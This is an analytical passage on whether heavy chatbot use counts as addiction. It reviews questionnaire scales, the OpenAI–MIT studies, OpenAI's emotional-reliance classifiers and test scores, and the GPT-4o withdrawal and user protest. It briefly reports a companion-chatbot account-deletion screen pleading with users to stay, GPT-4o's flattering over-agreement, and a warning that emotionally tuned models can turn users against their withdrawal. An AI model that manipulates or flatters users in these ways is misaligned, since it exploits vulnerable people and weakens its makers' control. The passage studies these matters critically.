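An AI company could copy much of this system, including the use of several indicators instead of one, a graded response, a right to contest automated decisions and a minimum set by a regulator. Ana's conversations until three in the morning resemble Dean's overnight deposits, and her three deleted accounts resemble self-exclusion. She has also told the chatbot about her break-up and lost friendships, so the company may know far more about her troubles than a betting site knows about Dean's. Reading those conversations for signs of harm would intrude on her privacy more than counting deposits does. The company would also not see what she says to a rival's chatbot.

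Chatbot use has no good equivalent of the money a gambler loses. Dean's firm can count the £450 he lost, compare it with typical incomes and set a threshold. Someone who spends forty hours a week with a chatbot could be working, studying for a degree or avoiding everyone, and the hours alone do not show which. The minimum number of interactions would also be hard to copy, because it depends on an accepted estimate of how many customers have a problem.

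The companies' incentives differ too. Dean's losses are the gambling firm's income, whereas on a flat monthly subscription Ana's late nights use the AI company's computing power and bring in no extra revenue. But a company that wants her to renew, or that sells advertising or charges by use, still gains if she finds it hard to leave.

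## Questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction"

Researchers can test a gambling firm's detection model against the PGSI, which many of them accept as a rough measure of problem gambling. No chatbot questionnaire is as widely accepted. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) counted at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction little more than two years after ChatGPT's release. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a review of publications up to January 2026, found at least seven. Neither the ICD nor the DSM lists a disorder of chatbot use, so each team decided for itself what its questions should detect.

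### Eleven items about ChatGPT

Yu, Chen and Yang published the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale in 2024, after testing it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. People rate its eleven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Suh and colleagues, who used a version of the scale, trace its structure to older measures of problematic internet use, smartphone use and gaming, which borrowed from the criteria for drug and behavioural disorders. The table compares the content of the items with the nearest gaming criterion in DSM-5 and the nearest of Kimberly Young's questions about the internet.

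| What the ChatGPT items cover | DSM-5 gaming criterion | Young's question (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with ChatGPT | Preoccupation with games | Preoccupied with the internet? |
| Anxiety and irritability when it is unavailable | Withdrawal symptoms | Restless or irritable when cutting down? |
| Trouble regulating use, including failed attempts to reduce it | Failed attempts to control playing | Repeatedly failed to cut back? |
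| Interference with tasks and sleep | Jeopardising a relationship, job or opportunity | Risked losing a relationship, job or opportunity? |
| Hiding use from others | Deceiving others about the amount of play | Lied about the amount of use? |
| Turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety | Playing to escape a negative mood | Going online to relieve a bad mood? |

Interference with tasks and sleep is a much weaker criterion than putting a job at risk. The last row also means something different for a chatbot, because many people open one to talk about what is worrying them. Agreeing with that item may only show that they used the product as they intended. In the first weeks after her break-up, Ana would agree with it and with the item about anxiety when the service is down, but she would disagree with most of the others, so her total would be low.

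In the Taiwanese sample, scores rose with time spent on ChatGPT and with depression. Suh and colleagues take the link with depression as evidence that the scale measures more than heavy use. It may, but part of the link comes from the questions themselves, as with the Facebook scales.

Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, gave a translation of the scale to 301 adults and tested whether the answers reflected a single trait. They declared the scale valid, although two measures of fit missed the usual standards. One should exceed 0.90 and was 0.819; the other should stay below about 0.08 and was 0.178. They had also derived the single trait from the same 301 people they tested it on, 105 of whom reported zero hours of ChatGPT use. Maral and colleagues had already produced a Turkish version of the scale.

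Scores from these studies can't be compared directly. The Turkish team used five answer options instead of four. Suh and colleagues also used five, but they dropped two of the eleven items and added one about becoming fully absorbed.

Other scales have weaker items. In *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* (GAI is generative AI), Zhang, Leng and Xu include "I use GAI more frequently" and "I intend to increase my usage of GAI to enhance performance". An accountant whose firm bought a licence last month would agree with both. The scale also includes items on copying the output unchanged and completely trusting it, which concern misplaced trust rather than control. The paper takes its concept of dependence from work on internet and mobile phone addiction and cites Young.

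### A quarter at high risk, whatever the answers

El-Sayed, Alsenany and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers*, wrote 22 items on compulsive behaviour, overdependency, functional impairment, withdrawal and tolerance. They drew these five headings from Griffiths's components and the DSM-5 criteria for drug problems, then used them to sort interview responses from seven researchers. For the main study they recruited 718 nursing researchers in Egypt and Saudi Arabia who used AI tools at least three times a week, largely through Facebook and WhatsApp groups.

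Each item is scored from 1 (rarely) to 5 (always), with no option for "never". El-Sayed and colleagues averaged each person's answers and classed the bottom quarter of participants (below 2.2) as low risk, the middle half as moderate risk, and the top quarter (3.4 or above) as high risk.

Because the cut-off was set at the top quarter of scores, about 25% of participants would have been classed as high risk whatever they answered. The cut-off would fall in a group who all used AI sensibly and rise in a group who were all in serious trouble, but the top quarter would be classed as high risk in both. A high rank doesn't by itself indicate a disorder, just as a boy in the top quarter for height is tall for his age but not necessarily ill.

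Outside the original sample, 3.4 is a fixed score that could label nobody at one university as high-risk and most of the staff at another. El-Sayed and colleagues did not compare it with clinicians' judgments or with the quality of anyone's research, so there is no reason to think that anything changes at that score. The published averages for half the sample work out at about 3.3, so two more points in total across the 22 items would move an average participant into the high-risk group. That average is also hard to reconcile with the cut-offs, because the top quarter would need to average about 4.4 out of 5 even if everyone in the lower groups scored as high as their group allowed.

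El-Sayed and colleagues state that the scale is not diagnostic and that a high score does not mean clinical addiction. They recommend it for screening and say that high scores warrant "self-reflection or organizational attention". Self-reflection carries little risk, but organizational attention could mean that a manager is told an employee is at "high risk" of AI addiction, based on a label defined so that a quarter of the sample would receive it.

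Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a better scale in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*. They criticized earlier teams for assuming addiction from the start and not keeping separate data for testing. They tried a longer questionnaire on 1,508 people in China and the United States, cut it to nine items, one for each DSM-5 gaming criterion, and tested the short version on 1,426 others. Using a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, they estimated that 5–10% were in the problematic range. Their method did not fix this estimate in advance, unlike El-Sayed's figure of a quarter, but high scores alone don't show that people have a disorder. Sun and colleagues also report that the symptoms were connected much as they are in internet gaming disorder, which is less surprising given that every item was based on a gaming criterion.

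Prevalence figures elsewhere vary as widely as they once did for gaming. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, when the sample had shrunk from 5,057 to 3,843. In a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, 33% showed addictive patterns, although twice as many said they had tried and failed to use AI less.

### Four kinds of evidence

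Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues think that measuring "ChatGPT addiction" repeats an old mistake. Their co-author Billieux had criticised applying drug addiction criteria to other behaviours ten years earlier, and all four of the scales they found followed those criteria. They write that new technologies regularly set off moral panics, especially when people adopt them suddenly and daily life changes as a result. In their view, researchers should have convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment before calling a behaviour addictive.

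They concluded that research on ChatGPT had not supplied this evidence. They feared that the label would lead to unnecessary treatment and to excessive regulation of tools that benefit most users.

Several scales ask about control and impairment, but they add up the answers, so a high total need not involve either. Requiring evidence of all four would prevent high scores on one from making up for low scores on another.

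The argument covers only what studies had shown by early 2025, when most had surveyed students just once. It leaves open whether some people are in the state that Ana reaches after eight months. She would probably meet all four requirements if the habit, or her failure to stop it, makes her miserable. The worry about regulation is a separate matter, since a government could require safeguards that do not depend on a diagnosis, as Britain did with gambling.

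### Accounts from Reddit and the clinic

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, accept that overdiagnosis is a danger but answer that "letting real problems go undiagnosed" also harms people. To find such problems they analysed 334 entries from 14 forums on Reddit, a discussion site, in which people described chatbot use that they found addictive. They sorted the accounts into three types:

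- *Escapist roleplay*: immersion in invented stories and characters.
- *Pseudosocial companion*: attachment to the chatbot as a friend or partner.
- *Epistemic rabbit hole*: an endless pursuit of answers and information.

Many of the accounts described what the researchers call the "AI Genie", the experience of getting exactly what one wants with hardly any effort. People differed in what helped them stop. For instance, replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to work better for those caught up in role-play. A therapist could use that finding whether or not the condition is an addiction.

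Unlike the questionnaires, the accounts let people describe in their own words what went wrong. They cannot show how common the trouble is, because Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". When looking for suitable forums, they also counted a post as relevant if it fitted Griffiths's definition of behavioural addiction, which partly predetermined their finding that the symptoms match his components. The researchers also could not examine anyone for depression or another condition that might explain the behaviour better.

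Their paper opens with a screen that Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, showed to people deleting their accounts. It warned them that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". Someone who changed her mind after reading it would report on a questionnaire that she had failed to quit. Her answer would not show how much of the failure was due to her own weakened control and how much to the company pleading with her to stay.

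Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali also worry about designers' choices. In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, they suggest that personalised replies, emotional validation and instant gratification could turn support into dependence. *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis*, a September 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times, goes much further. It likens free chatbots to a drug pusher's samples at the school gate and calls chatbot dependence "probably lifelong and difficult to cure". Nobody could have known that about a product that, as the commentary notes, had been widely available for three years.

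The commentary, however, agrees with the sceptics about diagnosis and calls it far too early to add chatbot addiction to the DSM or ICD. It recommends that clinicians ask about chatbots whenever a patient develops new symptoms or old ones get worse. Clinicians who did so would find some of the people Shen and colleagues worry about, without first having to decide what to call the problem.

Vasiliu describes a patient whom this approach would suit. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression had created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all modelled on one idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two non-romantic characters resembling caring sisters, and he improved over the next ten days. A single case with ten days of follow-up proves little about treatment, but the psychiatrist was able to help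 without diagnosing chatbot addiction or making the man give up the chatbot.

### One label for three subjects

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies found by searching two large databases in July 2025. Almost all were surveys, 17 came from China, and 20 had questioned college or university students. The studies used "dependence", "addiction", "overreliance" and "compulsive use" more or less interchangeably. Two 2025 papers differed on whether dependence is addiction: one treated AI dependency as a recognised form of behavioural addiction, and the other treated dependence as generally falling short of addiction. A third paper was meant to study reliance but measured emotional bonding, and a fourth used "problematic use" to mean plagiarism and cheating.

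Dagnino and colleagues therefore ignored the labels and regrouped the studies by what their questions measured. They found three subjects:

| What the studies measured | What went with higher scores |
|---|---|
| Addiction-like or compulsive use | Depression, loneliness, social anxiety, escapism, low self-esteem |
| Handing mental work to AI | Academic stress, trust in AI, weaker skills, worse performance when AI is unavailable |
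| Emotional dependence | Loneliness, anxious attachment, seeing the AI as human, warm or always available |

A student who lets a chatbot write her essays and a lonely man who cannot bear to stop talking to one need different remedies. If a newspaper reports that a third of students are "dependent on AI", readers cannot tell which of these problems the students have. Most of the surveys in the review questioned each person only once, so the review leaves open whether lonely people turn to chatbots or heavy use makes people lonelier.

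### People who call themselves dependent

Questionnaire scores also conflict with people's own judgments of whether they are dependent. In the summer of 2025, *Always Want to Use it for Everything* surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. The survey included items from several scales and a direct question about whether they felt dependent, and 74 agreed that they did. On the dependence scales, those 74 scored on the "disagree" side overall, as did the other 216. Even for the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots," the typical answer among the 74 was 2 out of 4.

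People who felt dependent typically opened a chatbot several times a day and the others several times a week, but session length did not clearly differ between the groups. The dependent group also liked AI more and agreed more strongly that it made life easier and improved their abilities. Only five of them used it for companionship, such as talking to favourite characters.

The researchers conclude that existing measures miss what dependence is like for young adults. Their participants wrote about losing skills and confidence. A programmer noticed his coding getting worse because he now spent his time reviewing what the chatbot wrote, and another participant felt unable to make a decision without consulting it. Questions about hiding one's use or feeling irritable would not detect either problem.

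But the scales may be right about most of these people, since someone can be dependent without being addicted. A low score does not prove that nothing is wrong, because a programmer who is losing his skills has a problem that does not involve craving.

### What people use it for, and how often

Suh and colleagues followed up with participants from an earlier team's 2024 study. That team had asked 89 adults to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, for social and emotional matters such as managing stress, while 60 others carried on as usual. At the end, the participants said why they used AI: for practical help, entertainment, company or escape. A year later, 114 of the 149 completed the modified Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale.

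All four motives predicted somewhat higher scores a year later. The researchers then tested whether how often people used AI, or whether they used it for emotional purposes, might explain the link. Among people who had sought company, emotional purpose accounted for 77% of the link and frequency for 22%. Among those who had sought escape, the figures were 52% and 17%. These percentages come from separate calculations, so they can't be added together, and Suh and colleagues warn that they are unstable in a sample this small. Emotional purpose accounted for more of the link than frequency did for every motive, including practical help.

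If that holds up, a company that counts only hours or messages is tracking the less informative signal. But there are reasons to doubt it. The researchers measured emotional purpose with two items, using AI "to manage my feelings" and "to overcome certain difficulties", and the scale for problematic use already includes turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Two measures with such similar questions will correlate. The researchers also measured purpose and problematic use at the same time, so they could not establish which came first. And Vasiliu draws almost the opposite conclusion from the trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, that how often people use a chatbot matters more than the type of conversation.

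Hardly anyone in the study had a serious problem, so the results describe differences among people who were mostly fine. The average score was 1.62 out of 5, only seven people scored above the midpoint, and nobody averaged 4 or more. Suh and colleagues left out the item about failed attempts to cut down because another questionnaire in the survey covered it, which removed the most direct question about control from their main measure.

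The experiment is the only part of the study in which researchers decided who would use a chatbot for emotional purposes. A year later, they found no reliable difference between the two groups in problematic use or anything else they compared. On average, five weeks of emotional use did not start a lasting habit. That might not hold for eight months of use, like Ana's, and the people who left the study were more impulsive and more likely to have had a mental health condition.

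The study also did not identify a type of person at risk. Loneliness and mental health at the start did not predict problematic use, though the sample was too small to detect weak effects. Only age predicted it, with older participants scoring higher. Dagnino and colleagues found that younger people were at greater risk of compulsive use, but only three of this study's 114 participants were under 26.

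### Borrowing WHO's criteria for gaming

To find out whether any of this amounts to a disorder, Montag and Becker propose in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?* (August 2026) that researchers test whether WHO's criteria for gaming disorder apply to excessive AI use. A clinician would look for the same three features, with AI in place of games, and would also have to find functional impairment.

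Montag and Becker want to "set the bar high", so that only dramatic consequences count. They imagine someone whose relationship breaks up because he has fallen in love with an AI, and someone who stops trusting her own judgment, cannot work without AI and perhaps loses her job. That is stricter than ICD-11, which requires significant impairment but not consequences this dramatic. Ana at eight months has all three features and is in trouble at work, but she has neither lost her job nor reached the twelve months that WHO normally requires. A clinician following WHO's text might still diagnose her if her symptoms were severe, but one who waited for dramatic consequences would not.

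Their second example is also ambiguous. A woman who cannot do her job without AI may have lost a skill she needs, or she may have a job that nobody now does without AI. In the second case, she is no more impaired than a short-sighted man who needs glasses to drive.

Montag and Becker take criteria written for games and replace the game with a chatbot, which looks like the method that Billieux and colleagues criticised. But they treat the match between the two as a question to investigate, and their criteria cannot be met without impairment. They also do not blame AI alone, since genes, personality, stress and social support all help determine who falls ill. They had already written a 2026 paper with Daniel King and Billieux, *From AI Psychosis to Brain Rot*, whose title describes "pseudo-diagnoses" as a danger to genuine psychological and medical discovery. When a name spreads before anyone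 has examined patients, people can miss other causes of the patients' trouble.

Unlike the questionnaire studies so far, a proper test would need participants who seek help for their chatbot use. Clinicians would have to interview them, check for other disorders, and see them again a year later. When WHO's experts met to discuss gaming, they could point to clinics that were already treating players. Vasiliu's review found that research on chatbots still lacked that link with patients.

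## OpenAI's category of emotional reliance

Researchers who use questionnaires to study ChatGPT depend on what people report about themselves. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, also has users' conversations. In October 2025 it published an estimate of how many users were unusually attached to the chatbot and announced that it had trained the chatbot to respond to them differently. This work built on two studies that OpenAI had run with the MIT Media Lab and published earlier that year.

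### Three million conversations

For the first study in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations, without any human reading them. Each classifier used a language model to answer one question about a conversation with yes, no or unsure. Five broad questions covered loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. If a conversation matched any of these, narrower questions followed, such as whether the chatbot had called the user "honey" or "sweetie".

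The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. In November 2024 they also invited both groups to take a short survey, and 4,076 people replied.

Emotional conversations were rare and came mostly from a few people. Among roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this group. People who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, though the researchers could match survey answers to conversations for only about 400 people. Nine months before OpenAI removed a model that many people loved,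 both power users and the other users surveyed said that changes to the model's voice or personality would bother them, power users slightly more so.

The classifiers detect emotional language, not harm. A woman who uses the chatbot to rehearse a difficult talk with her mother might trigger several of them and benefit from the practice. Over three months, most power users' conversations stayed about as emotional or became less so, while a small group's became more emotional. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the increase.

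### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), the second study, was a randomised trial. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of interacting with three types of conversation. People used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and discussed daily personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, daily impersonal topics, or anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, the last with the scale by Yu, Chen and Yang.

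On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so the chatbot may have harmed these people, or people who were already struggling may have talked to it more. Hardly anyone used it as much as Ana does. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes.

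The effects of the assigned topics are better evidence because people were assigned to them at random. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but they scored lower on emotional dependence and problematic use. Among heavier users, impersonal topics were associated with more emotional dependence than free choice was. A company that watches only for emotional talk might therefore miss some people who become dependent through ordinary questions. The engaging voice did no more harm than text, and its results were slightly better at ordinary levels of use. All these differences were small, at most 0.11 on scales that go up to 4 or 5.

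Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited for the trial finished it, and those who left may have fared differently. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any earlier change. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary of both studies, adds that they covered only English conversations with participants in the United States, and that changes in well-being may take longer than a month to appear.

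### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement about users in distress, listed emotional reliance among the problems the company was working on. OpenAI later defined the category and published figures on it in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, released on 27 October 2025, when the company was already facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The post contrasts healthy engagement with concerning patterns of use, such as a person showing signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

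Ana does not fit this description in the first weeks after her break-up, because she still works and sees her friends. After eight months she probably does. OpenAI's example, like WHO's definition of gaming disorder, requires some harm to the rest of a person's life, but it does not require impaired control or a minimum duration, as WHO's does. Someone who calmly decided he preferred a chatbot to his friends could therefore fall into the category, though he would not have an addiction under Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues' definition of behavioural addiction. A looser definition is defensible if it only changes the chatbot's reply, whereas a doctor would need much stronger grounds to diagnose an illness.

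OpenAI drew on a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care doctors, contributed by writing model answers, analysing and rating the chatbot's replies, and giving general advice. OpenAI defined the categories itself and then asked outside experts to review them.

OpenAI trains its chatbot to encourage contact with other people. In its published example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The recommended reply thanks the user, describes the chatbot as an addition to human company instead of a replacement, and ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. Casey Newton objected to that ending in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, published in his technology newsletter Platformer. He thought it odd to reduce someone's dependence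 by inviting them to keep talking and compliment the chatbot. A therapist might ask the same question to find out why the user finds other people so difficult, so a lot depends on how the chatbot responds to the answer.

### What the figures measure

OpenAI published six figures about emotional reliance, and they measure quite different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.15% of weekly users | Estimated share of people active in a given week who show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT |
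| 0.03% of messages | Estimated share of messages with such signs |
| About 80% fewer | Estimated fall, in real use, in replies that did not fully follow OpenAI's guide, compared with the GPT-5 version of 15 August |
| 97% against 50% | Share of replies that followed the guide in more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations, as scored by an automated grader, for the new and previous GPT-5 |
| 42% fewer | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians (507 cases) |
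| 71–77% | How often clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable, in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide |

Newton multiplied the first figure by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. This gives a useful sense of scale but does not measure how many people are harmed. OpenAI's estimate is of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", and a person can be strongly attached without losing friends or missing work. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

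The jump from 50% to 97% comes from a deliberately hard test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one of the safety reports the company publishes with its models, explains that the test was built around cases its existing models were handling badly. The 50% score therefore does not mean that the older model went wrong in half of its ordinary conversations with attached users. A language model grades each reply by checking whether it contains anything that OpenAI's policy forbids.

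The clinicians' ratings are more independent of the company's policy, but the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Two people rating replies by coin toss would agree half the time, so this is better than chance but far from a consensus. The automated grader's 97% therefore cannot mean that 97% of the replies would satisfy any given psychiatrist. A grader with a written guide can be more consistent than a group of experts without being more accurate.

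None of the six figures measures whether users benefited. Suppose Ana tells the chatbot at two in the morning that nobody else understands her, and it replies warmly that she deserves human company too. OpenAI would count that reply as a success whether she rang a friend the next day or felt rebuffed and moved to another company's chatbot. To find out whether the new replies help, OpenAI could randomly give some consenting users the new replies and others the old ones, then ask a month later about their sleep, friendships and work. It has already run a roughly similar trial with MIT.

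Newton also doubted that OpenAI's incentives are consistent. He wrote that while the company tries to reduce emotional dependence among some distressed users, it will be trying to make everyone depend more on its products for work, entertainment and web browsing.

### Finding one person in 667

If only 0.15% of users are emotionally reliant, they are hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot company has 1,000,000 weekly users, of whom 1,500 are emotionally reliant. Its detector catches 80% of those 1,500 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

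- It flags 1,200 of the 1,500 true cases and misses 300.
- It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people.
- In total it flags 11,185 people, of whom about 11% are true cases.

Nearly nine in ten of the people the detector flags have no problem, even though it is right about 99% of the people who have none. The gambling firm's much cruder model in the earlier example had almost as high a share of correct flags only because problem gamblers were 20 times as common there.

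False alarms also distort estimates of how common a problem is. If the company counted every flagged user as a real case, it would report that 1.1% of its users were emotionally reliant, more than seven times the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote, where it compares its task to testing for a rare disease and accepts some false positives in order to find a useful share of real cases. Its announcement does not give its detector's error rates, so readers cannot tell how much they affect the 0.15% figure.

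The company in the example could make half of its flags correct by cutting the share of other users it wrongly flags from 1% to about 0.12%. It could also add a second, independent check with the same accuracy and act only when both agree. This would leave 960 true cases and about 100 false ones, so about nine flags in ten would be correct, but the company would now miss 540 people. Real checks are rarely so independent. For example, a novelist who uses the chatbot to write love scenes could look attached to it in both checks.

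With 800 million users, the first detector would flag about nine million people a week, eight million of them wrongly. A needless reminder that friends are valuable does wrongly flagged users as little harm as a gambling firm's mistaken pop-up. The harm is greater if the company takes away something they have chosen, as OpenAI did when it began moving some conversations to a different model.

### Scores after October 2025

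OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. Within weeks, it published the next results in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which includes new scores for models it had already tested.

| Model | Score published in October | Score published in November |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 50.7% | 68.8% |
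| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | not yet released | 94.5% |

The August model's score rose 18 points in two weeks, though OpenAI announced no change to the model. The most likely reason is a change in the test or the grader, since OpenAI had warned that its new tests might change. The improvement OpenAI had announced in October was smaller on the later test. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational, scored slightly worse than the model it replaced.

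A model can also do worse on a test but better in real use. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons for longer before replying, scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the hard test (78.5% against 81.2%). It did better in a preliminary comparison on live users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result. The company explains that the hard test uses very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, so it measures behavior near the worst case.

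By May 2026 OpenAI was also using a different kind of test, in which a program plays a difficult user and responds to the chatbot's replies. The score is the share of the chatbot's replies that follow the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Instant scored 99.5% on emotional reliance and its successor, GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 96.3%. If bad replies occurred at random, a conversation with 20 replies would contain at least one about 10% of the time with the older model and 53% of the time with the newer one. Bad replies probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the real shares lower. OpenAI found that the difference in scores was not statistically significant and saw no increase in bad replies during live testing.

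The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *GPT 5.5*, a review of a related model's system card, that OpenAI's mental health measures test only whether the model broke the company's policy. This was still true in September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that the new model had improved on its predecessor in emotional reliance.

The same document describes stricter rules for users OpenAI knows or predicts are under 18. OpenAI trains the model to refuse romantic role-play with them and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. It also sets a lower threshold for emotional reliance than for adults. For users of every age, the model should not encourage relationships that are exclusive or likely to create dependency.

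### GPT-4o goes and comes back

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. Many users liked its warmth, but its answers could also be flattering, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too eager to agree.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers.

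A second dispute began in September. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models mid-chat on "sensitive and emotional topics". A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o could get replies from GPT-5 after she began describing her father's death.

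There is a good argument for routing. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. For someone in danger, that may matter more than a familiar style. But emotional topics come up in far more conversations than emotional reliance does, so most people affected by a broad routing rule would be neither in danger nor too attached. The rule would switch them to another model just as they had started to confide in the one they chose.

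### What the protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Many users openly defended their attachment. One wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression. Another had named the chatbot Rui and felt that he was no longer Rui on a different model. A third wrote, "The Human-AI connection is not a bug." Others described a working partnership, including one who used GPT-4o as a creative partner in a business and lost it without notice.

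About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional bond and about 13% a practical dependence, with 6% expressing both. More than half fitted none of the categories. Lai also found the language of rights and consent more often in posts that complained about losing a choice than in other posts (27.7% against 14.9%). The language of grief or friendship was not clearly more common in those posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest words, such as "forced", about half mentioned rights. That is a small number, but it suggests that people objected to how OpenAI made the change, separately from their feelings for the model.

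Wu studied a much larger set of 61,846 posts, from August 2025 to March 2026, in 38 languages. A language model sorted them into categories that Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, these shares mentioned each one (a post could count towards two):

- trust and the continuity of a relationship: 37%
- the style and quality of its replies: 31%
- users' rights and fair treatment: 29%
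- the lack of an equal replacement: 28%
- wider public or ethical values: 25%
- personalised help and a shared history of work: 11%

Both studies cover only people who protested in public, so they leave out those who quietly switched to GPT-5 or were glad to be rid of GPT-4o. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each. Lai also notes that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief.

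Other researchers interpret the protest as a symptom. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that users who come to see a model as a partner experience its removal as a broken relationship and resist the change. It suggests that regulators may have only a limited time to act before such attachments spread. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that newer models were colder and found that empathy had not changed. It suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment that the new model was worse. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal.

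This interpretation fits some of the posts, but it leaves out the business owner and much of the anger about choice. It also makes the protesters' objections hard to answer on their merits, because if opposing the removal of GPT-4o is a sign of unhealthy attachment, anyone who relies on the model will seem to confirm the diagnosis by objecting. Distress at losing the model shows dependence, but OpenAI's description also requires that the attachment damage the rest of the person's life, and a social media post seldom shows whether it has. Neither Lai nor Wu could check whether the user who credited GPT-4o with relieving depression was right or was getting worse without noticing.

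### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's conduct suggested that it accepted part of the complaint. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said that their comments had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a friendlier tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. It also announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, acknowledged that this would frustrate some users, and promised to keep working on a version for adults that would treat "adults like adults".

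OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because these improvements were ready and only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The percentage understates the demand. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, so the 0.1% seems to be calculated from a total that included many people who could not choose it. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people.

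OpenAI's announcement that it was withdrawing GPT-4o cited usage and did not mention emotional reliance. The company had earlier presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o partly because it reduced unhealthy levels of emotional reliance, and its own clinicians had rated GPT-4o's answers to attached users as worse. It still sold access to GPT-4o for more than three months after publishing those ratings. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behaviour did not match what its makers should want, and hoped that it would die soon. Roon later deleted the post.

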